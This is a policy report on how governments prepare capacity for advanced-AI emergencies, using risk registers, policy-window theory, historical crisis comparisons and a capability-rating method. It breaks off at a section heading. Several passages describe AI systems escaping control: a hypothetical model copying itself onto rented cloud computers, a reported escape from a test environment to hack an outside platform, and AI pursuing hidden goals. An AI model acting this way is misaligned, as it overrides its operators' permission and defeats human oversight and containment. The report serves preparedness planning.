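# How Governments Build Policy Capacity for Advanced AI Before a Crisis

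## What is policy capacity for advanced AI?

Policy capacity is the staff, knowledge, legal authority, money and working relationships that a government can draw on to make policy and carry it out. Presidents, ministers, governors and the officials under them can build this capacity for advanced AI before or during an emergency. Advance preparation means building it before an emergency and drafting plans for later use.

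Suppose that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, copies itself from its developer's network onto computers rented from a cloud company. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to show how much a government can work out without forecasting how likely such an event is. The government can try to find out now who would detect the event, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom that agency would have to consult, and what law would let an official demand access to the cloud company's machines or order a shutdown.

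Governments checking their policy capacity today would find gaps. The developer or the cloud company would probably notice an AI crisis first, because they own the machines, and the government would depend on one of them to report it. Responsibility within government is also unsettled. In Britain, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, a check of the state's ability to respond to emergencies, but Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out what all departments together would need in an AI crisis. In the United States, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the government to make one body its lead on AI risks and proposed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models.

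The case is plausible. In tests, language models have hacked into computers and copied themselves there, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports. In February, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By December, the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into an outside platform. It was the first publicly known incident of its kind, and two analysts at CNAS called it a warning shot, meaning an alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act. By October, even heads of frontier AI companies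 were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), though President Trump had pushed back, citing competition with China. California already requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Some officials treat the risk as less immediate. Britain's national risk register still lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on other problems, rather than a potential emergency in its own right.

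### Capability and capacity

A capability is one specific thing a government must be able to do, such as ordering a data centre to stop running a model. Capacity is how much of this ability it has. AI researchers also use "capability" for what a model can do, which causes some confusion when they talk to government officials. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a verb with an object, such as "contain a deployment" or "contain a model". This format helps rule out entries like "respond to AI risk", which is too vague for an official to act on.

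Advance preparation has five parts: knowledge, staff, authority, plans and relationships. In the case of the escaped model, knowledge means that somebody in government has already tested this model or a similar one and can therefore judge what damage the copy could do. Staff are people who can read the cloud company's logs and explain them to a minister, even at a weekend. Authority is a statute or order that lets the government compel the company to act, and a lawyer must have confirmed in advance that it covers this case. Plans set out who decides and what happens if the copy turns up in a second country. Relationships mean knowing whom to call at the AI labs, the cloud companies and the allied governments, and those people having some reason to trust the caller. Governments can pay for most of this, but trust takes time to build even with funding.

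If a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues is right, even a competent government could improvise little of this capacity during a crisis. They rated 13 government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios and judged that all but one would need preparation beforehand. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it, came out worst. Some of those scenarios called for 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with most of the set might still fail. The evidence is thin because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, the raters were its own members, and no capability had more than two raters. The team also concedes that its ratings of how fast a government could do something no state has tried are informed guesses. The exact proportion therefore deserves little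 weight. The more general point, that a response can fail because one capability is missing, is plausible without the ratings, and it bears on the new reporting laws. A report of an escaped model does some good only if the office that receives it can trace the copy, contain it and repair the harm.

CNAS divides policy capacity by purpose into situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response. All five parts of preparation serve each of these. Situational awareness means detecting new AI risks and opportunities, analysing them and telling the right people. To support it, CNAS recommends a properly funded CAISI and a better flow of information from developers. Agile policymaking means changing rules quickly and in proportion as threats change. Here CNAS recommends contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, written early enough to speed up a decision. Incident response means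 containing the damage when something goes wrong. For this, CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an imaginary emergency, and a formal review after each real one. The scheme is a sensible way to sort tasks, but it doesn't rank them, and a government with a limited budget will need a ranking.

### Preparing, regulating and using AI

Regulation puts duties on companies or other people, while preparation changes what the government itself can do. CNAS relies heavily on this distinction because it was writing for an administration that disliked regulation. It argues that the federal government can prepare for serious risks without burdensome rules, and that a government that understands the technology clearly is less likely to resort to sweeping ones.

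In practice, preparing for advanced AI and regulating it overlap. CNAS proposes that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy plan for mandatory information sharing and mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary arrangements prove too weak. The plan would be preparation until the government put it into force, when it would become regulation. CNAS also expects the voluntary arrangements to weaken because openness will cost companies more over time. If so, a government that starts by only preparing may later have to regulate just to keep the access to information it has now.

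Policy capacity for advanced AI is different from a government's ability to use AI in its own work. A tax office can run chatbots well for millions of people while nobody in the same government can tell whether a new frontier model helps an attacker break into a power grid. The two kinds of work may compete for the same scarce engineers, which is one reason to budget for them separately.

### Which officials

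An executive official is a head of government, minister, governor, agency head or civil servant, as distinct from a legislator. These officials' powers depend on the constitution they work under.

The United States has a presidential system, in which voters elect the president and the legislature separately. The president can direct federal agencies, but only within the laws Congress has passed and with the money it has granted. Much of the federal work on AI risk falls to executive branch bodies: CAISI, the White House science office, the National Security Council and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A British prime minister usually commands a majority in the House of Commons and so can expect to pass a bill when one is needed. Lack of parliamentary time or of agreement among ministers is more often the obstacle than a hostile legislature. The government's AI expertise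 sits largely in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies and tests frontier models, and the Cabinet Office co-ordinates emergency planning across departments.

A US governor runs state agencies and can declare an emergency under state law, but has no foreign intelligence service and no authority over data centres in other states. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that a government can cut off computing power more easily when the computers are on its own territory. By that measure, some governors are better placed than many prime ministers.

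### Acting early, acting late

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the "dilemma of control." A government can still steer a technology while it is young, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions have by then arranged their affairs around the technology, and that those with an interest in keeping it obstruct any change.

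Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too soon may lock in an ineffective measure, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge's difficulty was mainly that control gets harder with time. The evidence dilemma adds the possibility that research on the technology may never catch up with it.

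Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma and rarely read on to the remedies. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can correct later, keep several options open and avoid dependence on any one technology. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help a government avoid big mistakes with a technology it did not yet understand.

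Much advance preparation fits that advice. By the time a ban turns out to be mistaken, somebody has already lost a product or a business. A testing team that has been looking for the wrong danger can start looking for another next month, and a draft order that nobody needs can go unused. The lack of evidence is therefore a weaker argument against early preparation than against many early rules. It still has some force, because an agency will defend its budget, staff and view of the world, so a government can entrench a mistaken idea of the threat as surely as a mistaken rule.

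Delaying preparation carries a political risk as well as a physical one. CNAS argues that a disaster without safeguards in place could set off a public backlash against AI as a whole, much as nuclear construction stalled for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This argument appeals to people who want AI to advance quickly and might otherwise see no reason to prepare.

### Policy windows

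Even a sound proposal has to come at the right time to be adopted. The standard account of when that happens comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book has been cited more than 30,000 times, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three streams that run through government largely independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that people have come to think government should address. In the policy stream, analysts, civil servants and academics work on proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making change possible. Bringing them together usually takes what Kingdon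 called a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time, energy and money into persuading others that their proposal is the answer to a current problem.

The account reverses the textbook order of policymaking, in which officials identify a problem and then design a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so solutions may have to exist before anyone in power asks for them. They add that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone uses them. After an incident like the one in July, a minister with a draft shutdown power on file could ask for a decision within days, instead of having to commission a review that might arrive after attention had moved elsewhere.

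However, a crisis does not open a window by itself. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a shocking event depends on how clear its causes and harms are, whether organised groups are ready to press the matter, and existing capacity. An AI accident with a disputed cause could therefore have little effect on policy. Signé also describes later research that separates getting a measure onto the agenda from getting it adopted, the stage at which vetoes and party numbers begin to matter. Measures that an executive can take under existing authority are attractive partly because they face fewer vetoes. Large technology companies are also active in all three streams. They promote some problems over others, offer their own solutions and lobby for them, so the best-prepared proposal when a window opens may be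 a company's.

DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on definitions, which makes their findings hard to compare. Kingdon's framework is also more useful for explaining why a policy window opened than for predicting the next one.

### Unpopular, but not decisive

Salience is how much voters care about an issue when they choose whom to support, as distinct from their opinion of it. The two differ widely for AI.

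Americans have firm opinions about AI. In a poll Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarises a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 91% called AI guardrails important.

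Far fewer people vote on the question. EconoTimes also reports a survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which respondents could name as many issues as they liked. 85% named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 69% health care and 35% AI. Few people pick AI when pollsters make them choose. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May among 1,500 likely voters in contested districts, 1% picked it as the top priority for Congress. Much of the gap between 35% and 1% comes from the wording, and some perhaps from the date and the sample, so neither figure alone measures how important AI is to voters. Senior congressional staff also expect AI to rank low with voters. Only 6% of those surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

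Neither party has made the issue its own. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Officials who prepare quietly can therefore expect little reward from voters and, for now, little organised partisan resistance. Whether publicity would help or harm their work is disputed. AI may not remain a low priority for voters, and its importance to them already depends on the form it takes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress.

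## Does preparing before a crisis change the response?

A government with plans ready should respond better to a crisis than one without them, but only if the plans suit the crisis that arrives, and plans have a poor record of doing so. The usual argument for preparing in advance is that measures written in a hurry tend to be worse than those written beforehand, and that officials short of time in a crisis use whatever has already been drafted, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would lead one to expect.

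### Three crises compared

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by the London think tank Chatham House, examines how a crisis might lead to international rules on AI. Its researchers think binding agreement is close to impossible now and that a crisis could change this quickly, for better or worse. They chose three earlier crises that differed in reach and in the kind of response they prompted, and studied them using published material and interviews with experts.

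Of the crises compared, the financial crisis of 2007–08 had the best response. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed, and officials understood how trouble at one bank spread to others. They improvised the rescue, using emergency lending, bank guarantees and bailouts such as the US Troubled Asset Relief Program. Much of the reform that followed has lasted. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators agreed the Basel III rules on bank capital. Banks that score above a set threshold for importance to the world economy now automatically face closer supervision and must hold extra capital. Chatham House concedes that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. The same central banks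 and regulators were also in place while the danger built up, and although they made the rescue faster, they did not prevent the crash.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, leaving very little time to respond. About a third of England's hospital trusts found files locked, and the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, which had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. The rest of the response was mostly informal, with private firms leading at first and exchanging information with officials through personal contacts. Some trusts switched off their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread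 that evening by buying a domain name. Britain later centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. The attackers had used a known flaw, so prompt software updates would probably have protected the hospitals better than any response plan.

COVID-19 is a cautionary example because the World Health Organization (WHO) had an emergency committee and issued a response plan, but could not compel governments to follow it. Governments chose their own policies. Sweden relied on voluntary measures, China severely restricted movement, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. Governments also competed for vaccines and argued over the disease's origin. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States, but Chatham House judges that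 it leaves critical guidance missing or non-binding.

The researchers conclude from these cases that a crisis mostly speeds up the use of existing institutions and rarely creates new ones. That seems right, but it is harder to say in advance which institutions will turn out to be useful. The WHO dates from 1948, yet the study lists COVID-19 as a crisis with no institutional foundation to build on because the WHO was weak, which is easy to see in hindsight. Nuclear accidents give a better comparison, since the institution stayed the same. Within five months of Chernobyl in 1986, governments working through the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early warning and one on assistance. After Fukushima in 2011, which received the same top severity rating, the agency's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Having the institution was not enough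 to produce another treaty, though part of the reason may be that the 1986 conventions had already closed the most obvious gaps.

### Drafts that waited

The study's best example of a text drafted in advance comes from environmental diplomacy. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced the gases it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. A group led by the United States drafted an amendment to phase down HFCs years before enough governments would accept it. Once there was enough support, governments were able to agree relatively quickly, at Kigali in 2016. Chatham House thinks such a draft needs a settled core, covering its scope and main duties, and other parts that governments can adapt to the event. It also needs enforcement bodies that already exist. The amendment is good evidence that a draft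 can stay usable for years and shorten the last stage of a negotiation, but because no emergency forced the deal, it is weak evidence about what ministers do when they have only a week.

Britain in March 2020 is a more useful example of preparing before a crisis. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, officials had drafted a bill for a severe influenza outbreak. A version dated 21 January 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2023), included provisions such as the emergency registration of nurses. In a government paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials said they were turning this text into a coronavirus law and hoped to have it in force by 31 March, before the expected peak. According to *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020), a page on the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament, ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on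 19 March and it became law on 25 March, ahead of the target.

Sinclair, a legal commentator, points out that ministers made the main lockdown restrictions for England, in force from 26 March, under a public health Act of 1984. For the most drastic measure of the crisis, an existing power therefore mattered more than the new draft.

Officials had taken their time drafting Britain's coronavirus bill, but Parliament had only six days to consider it. In March 2020, HSF Kramer's *COVID-19 pressure points UK coronavirus bill* (2020) warned that the bill gave ministers "Henry VIII powers", which let them amend Acts of Parliament by regulation, and that Parliament was unlikely to examine such powers properly in a crisis. Members of several parties proposed cutting the Act's initial duration from two years to six months. Preparing a draft in advance saves time in an emergency, but may do nothing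 for scrutiny if the government keeps the draft private until then. Publishing it early would help with scrutiny, but would do the government some political harm.

It is hard to establish whether improvised measures are generally worse than planned ones, because nobody can rerun a crisis with the planned alternative. The bank rescues of 2008 were largely improvised, and they stopped the panic. But during the pandemic, Britain had to build mass testing and contact tracing from nothing, at enormous expense. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that lockdown, too, was "contrived in real time".

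### The wrong pandemic

Britain had a pandemic plan that looked serious on paper. Pandemic influenza topped the government's risk assessments from 2005 until just before COVID-19, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett (2024), who chairs the official inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

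In the UK government's 2019 risk assessment, officials planned for an influenza pandemic that might kill 820,000 people and for a new non-influenza disease that they assumed would kill 200. COVID-19 fell between these two scenarios. After the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, the health service had set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total, but nobody had worked out how to provide the same care for thousands of patients. Officials had a saying, "ready for flu, ready for anything", but they had never tested whether it was true.

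Neglecting prevention may have been a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong disease. The only UK-wide pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did. It therefore set out to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks and gave little attention to preventing them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more damage than the focus on influenza. Hancock had an interest in blaming the doctrine, having held office under it for 18 months, but Hallett also lists the neglect of prevention among the strategy's major flaws. Ministers abandoned the strategy almost as soon as the pandemic began, which counts against the claim that officials under pressure use the plans they already have.

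They had also had warnings. In February 2016, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. The exercise, named Alice, produced 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and the briefing and the comparison remained unfinished. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. Its organisers reported that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) records a minister telling Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and acted on each. Hallett found that 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in June 2020, though "acted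 on" may have meant only that work had started.

Some of the delay came from preparing for a different emergency. In late 2018 and 2019 the Cabinet Office moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a British exit from the European Union without a deal, and the board responsible for influenza readiness did not meet for a year. But Yellowhammer also helped the pandemic response. Ministers told the inquiry that it had brought in about 15,000 extra staff, whom the government could later move to pandemic work, and that officials had learned about the country's supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. The government could reassign these staff to a new problem more easily than it could adapt a strategy written for influenza.

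South Korea and Taiwan did better with different preparations. South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak, then built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from the SARS epidemic of 2002–03. Both identified and isolated early COVID-19 cases quickly, while Britain had no system for doing this on a large scale. The two countries differ from Britain in many other ways, so preparation cannot explain all of the difference in results. Their experience is still the most direct evidence in the inquiry's report that the right preparation changes a response.

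British officials had a reasonable defence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit, said that nobody could plan for every possibility and that her unit lacked the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios. Hallett replied that a large coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and both can be right. Planners have methods for dividing their effort among several possible futures, but these methods also require staff.

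### A ready plan for a different problem

The Iraq War complicates the advice to keep policy proposals on file. From the late 1990s, a Washington think tank called the Project for the New American Century argued for removing Saddam Hussein. Its allies in George W. Bush's administration included Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, but until September 2001 they were one faction among several. Colin Powell's State Department was wary of acting alone, other officials cared mainly about Russia and China, and Bush had campaigned against nation-building.

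The attacks of 11 September made senior US officials afraid of something much worse, such as a terrorist release of smallpox. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but officials believed its government held weapons of mass destruction, and a proposal to overthrow it began to look like an answer. The public did not demand an invasion until the administration started to argue for one. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found that Iraq had not been producing such weapons.

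In the case of Iraq, officials used an existing proposal, and the result was a disaster because its supporters had designed it for a different problem. Preparation made the response more likely but no more suitable. It also mattered who had prepared, since the Pentagon largely ignored the State Department's planning for governing Iraq after the war.

An AI-assisted attack could similarly strengthen people who already wanted wider surveillance or a faster race with China, whether or not either policy would have prevented it. The analogy is limited because a handful of people already in office could decide on the war, while many AI measures need the cooperation of companies or a vote in a legislature. The comparison is still a reason to write down which events each draft measure would address and which it would not.

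### Will there be a warning shot?

People who keep plans ready for a crisis usually expect a warning shot to come first. Critics doubt that one will come, or that governments will understand it if it does.

An alarming event will lead to limits on AI only if several conditions are met. It has to happen early enough for governments to act. People need to feel its effects suddenly, because they get used to harm that builds up slowly. The event must surprise them, or they will have no reason to change their minds. They have to see AI as the cause and want less of it rather than more. Someone with standing must also have a workable response ready.

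Many of the events that people imagine would fail at least one of these conditions. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as they have still not settled the origin of COVID-19. The public might also want more AI afterwards, to design vaccines and watch for outbreaks. A cyberattack that cut off power or fuel would be obvious, but governments could respond by buying AI for defence. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether AI had played any part. Armies that see a rival use AI successfully will probably want it themselves. Having a response ready is the only one of these conditions that is largely within a government's control.

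However, these conditions are stricter than many governments need, because they define success as restraining AI development. A minister who only wants an incident-reporting law, or money for a testing team, might get it after an event that meets half the conditions.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht suggests that safeguards may stop minor misuse and leave only rare, large attacks by determined groups, so that there are no small warnings. Near misses seldom make national headlines, and job losses may be too gradual to make news in any single month. Even serious harm can look familiar. A cyberattack planned with AI resembles the work of a skilled gang, and politicians may have moved on by the time investigators discover that AI was involved.

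Leicht also worries that the first event to catch the public's attention will be the wrong one. A deepfake that swings an election or frightens investors could bring in new laws and new experts that have little to do with the larger risks. He compares this to the Maginot Line. France finished those fortifications in 1938 to stop an infantry assault like those of the First World War, but the German army went around them in 1940. Leicht expects the first shock to matter most, because by the second one politicians will have taken sides and passed their laws.

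The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is partial evidence against him, because it became widely known and AI was clearly the cause. But it did not settle the argument over whether to slow AI down. People can read a near miss as a sign that disaster was close or that it was never likely, and they tend to choose whichever fits what they already think. A mild warning can even do harm. Swine flu was less severe than expected in 2009, and Hallett found that this gave British governments a false sense of security.

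One good reply to the sceptics is that a warning can come without a disaster. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 alarmed many officials because of what the system could do, and within a year Britain had held an international summit and set up its AI Safety Institute, although the summit's declaration was not binding. Accidents also help engineers, whether or not they move voters, because investigators can study exactly what failed, as they do after an air crash. The sceptics' doubts are a better argument against waiting for a crisis than against preparing for one. Leicht himself wants more capacity to establish quickly whether AI played a part in an incident, and that capacity has to be in place beforehand. A government that takes his argument seriously would also propose any measure that could pass now instead of waiting.

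### What so few cases can prove

Chatham House credits the success of the 2008 response to four conditions that held at the same time: harm to all the major economies, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause and concentrated authority. Three crises are too few to show which of these conditions mattered, or whether two would have been enough. The researchers also knew how each crisis had ended when they chose it, and famous crises are a biased sample. A crisis that preparation prevented may leave nothing to study, and a government that coped without a plan rarely gets a public inquiry.

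Hindsight also affects the British inquiry. Anyone who reads the old exercises after 2020 will notice the passages on quarantine and testing, and Hallett believes investing in a testing system would plainly have been worthwhile. An official in 2016 had no way of knowing which of the many passages would matter. The Cabinet Office was directly involved in at least 32 emergencies between 2009 and the inquiry's hearings, and most presumably produced lessons too.

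Comparisons within a single crisis are more convincing because so much else stays the same. In March 2020 the British government had already drafted an emergency bill, which became law within a week of being introduced. But it had no system for mass testing and had to build one while people were dying. Parliament can pass emergency laws quickly when the parties agree, so it is impossible to say how many days the draft saved. According to Woolhouse, nobody had written guidelines on when to impose a lockdown, the most important decision of that month.

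## How can a government choose what to prepare for?

No government can prepare for every AI emergency people have imagined, so officials need a way to choose. They usually use a risk register, a list of threats ranked by how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Britain's influenza plan came from a similar process. The method suits AI even less well, because nobody has a reliable figure for the likelihood of most AI emergencies. Officials can instead set likelihood aside and look for capabilities that would help in many different emergencies.

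### How a risk register works

Britain keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The latest public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. For each risk, the department responsible describes a reasonable worst case, the worst version of the event that is still plausible. Older guidance to departments, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), says this is to keep officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

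The department then scores the risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and panels of outside experts review the result. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 begin at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it among the most significant of the 95 risks listed.

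Ranking works reasonably well for floods and storms, where officials have long records. A common scale also makes it harder for a department to exaggerate the threat it knows best. Any replacement for ranking would also have to limit this exaggeration.

### Why AI fits badly

Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. A single likelihood score hides this disagreement. If one group of experts put the chance of a serious loss of control within five years at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, the same event would score 1 with the first group and 4 with the second. Averaging the two estimates would produce a figure that neither group believes.

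The time limit on the assessment is another difficulty, though a smaller one than critics suggest. Mengesha and colleagues write that the British assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The UK Government now applies the two-year limit only to malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because attackers change their methods quickly, and it looks five years ahead for everything else. The 2026 guide also mentions no minimum likelihood, although the classified assessment may still have one. The government chooses these limits, and its *Fact Sheet 2* shows that an early version of the assessment covered risks up to 20 years ahead.

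In one of British officials' scenarios for 2030, AI systems outperform human experts at almost all mental work from 2029 and pursue hidden goals of their own. A department could assess an accidental loss of control of such systems now, because the present limit for accidental risks is five years. The limit for deliberate attacks is two years, so the department could not yet assess an attack using the same systems.

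Such an event is not on the register mainly because the UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk. An acute risk, by contrast, is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which includes 26 of them. Departments must also show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse. The guide's example is that AI can speed up cyberattacks and let less skilled people launch them.

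That treatment suits AI-assisted crime, where AI worsens a threat that officials already plan for, but it fits an escaped model poorly. An escape is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, so it meets the government's definition of an acute risk. A week after the 2026 register came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, replied that the science department's own AI risk register already contained some, but he did not say that the next edition would. So part of the British government has written these scenarios down, but not in the document that the rest of the government, local emergency planners and businesses use.

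Some of these complaints are older than the concern about AI. Simon Harwood of Cranfield University told a House of Lords inquiry that the register held "things that we are comfortable with" (UK Parliament transcript). In the Lords debate on the inquiry's findings, a committee member said that officials had rarely thought beyond two years and that the system was biased against unlikely but very damaging events (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the method, partly so that departments can consider several scenarios for a risk instead of one. Changes will follow from 2027, according to its progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

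### Planning without probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a stronger definition, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data will not settle it.

Since the early 2000s, planners have had methods for deciding what to prepare for without first asking which future is most likely. They test a proposed measure in a large number of imagined futures and look for those in which it fails. They then change the measure, or combine it with another, and test again. They also agree in advance on signs that would lead them to revisit the plan. Mengesha and colleagues say this approach has shaped Dutch flood protection, US defence planning and financial supervision, but that no government has seriously applied it to AI.

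A planner working this way can choose a measure for either of two good reasons. It may help in many possible futures and do little harm in any, which makes it a no-regret measure. Or it may give cheap protection against the very worst futures, even if it is useless in the rest. These reasons can favor different measures, and deciding between them is much of the difficulty.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argues for resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. He describes four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, in which AI accidents of varying seriousness reduce the technology's benefits. He argues that resilience helps in all four, and that a country that manages accidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. However, the futures all assume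 that AI brings large benefits and differ only in the harm it does, so they can't show whether spending on resilience would be worthwhile if the benefits turned out to be small.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a UK House of Lords committee, also favoured general resilience. It quotes Tim Watson, a cyber security professor, who thought that listing particular dangers was useful but warned that optimising for them often damages the ability to cope with anything else. Watson has a point, but telling officials to "be resilient" is as vague as telling them to "respond to AI risk". Somebody still has to decide which teams and equipment to fund and which powers to grant.

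### From scenarios to ratings

Governments can use capability-based planning to choose what to prepare for. Planners write a wide range of scenarios, list what a government might need to do, and judge how useful each action would be in each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues have adapted the method to AI emergencies.

One method starts with four kinds of threat: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks or accidents, and AI-assisted cyber incidents. The next step is to choose three yes-or-no questions for each kind, before collecting any scenarios. For loss of control, the questions are whether only a few actors have the AI system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For cyber incidents, they are whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated, and whether the AI acts without a human's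 approval.

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, or 32 across the four kinds of threat. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe when several fitted. Its library contains 28 scenarios according to the text and 29 according to one of the charts, so the team presumably left a few combinations empty. The questions are meant to stop planners from filling the library with versions of whatever worries them most. Different questions would still produce a different library, but critics can at least see which ones the planners asked.

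The list of 65 capabilities comes next. Each capability pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". A rater considers one capability and one scenario at a time, and writes down the reasons for a judgement before giving the scores below.

| Score | What the rater judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A (applicable) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
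| D (deployable) | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | 0 or 1 |
| N (necessary) | Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it? | 0 or 1 |
| E (effectiveness) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| X (side effects) | How much harm would using it do? | 1 financial and operational cost only, 2 significant, 3 severe |
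| S (severity) | How bad is the scenario itself? | 1 national, 2 global catastrophe, 3 a threat to humanity's existence |

If a capability is not applicable, the rater leaves its other scores blank. A side effect counts as severe if it would last for years after the government stopped, or if it would fall on people who faced little of the original danger.

The scores depend on when in the scenario the government acts, so the team also has a procedure for choosing that moment. The rater divides the scenario into a series of moments and picks the earliest one at which the need has arisen, a government acting in good faith knows about it and agrees to act, and the action can reach its target. For example, if a model escapes to rented computers, a power to cut off those computers is no use until somebody notices that the model has gone. To score D, the rater moves forward to the last moment before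 delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. If a government starting from nothing could be ready by then, it does not need to prepare that capability in advance.

### Rules for choosing

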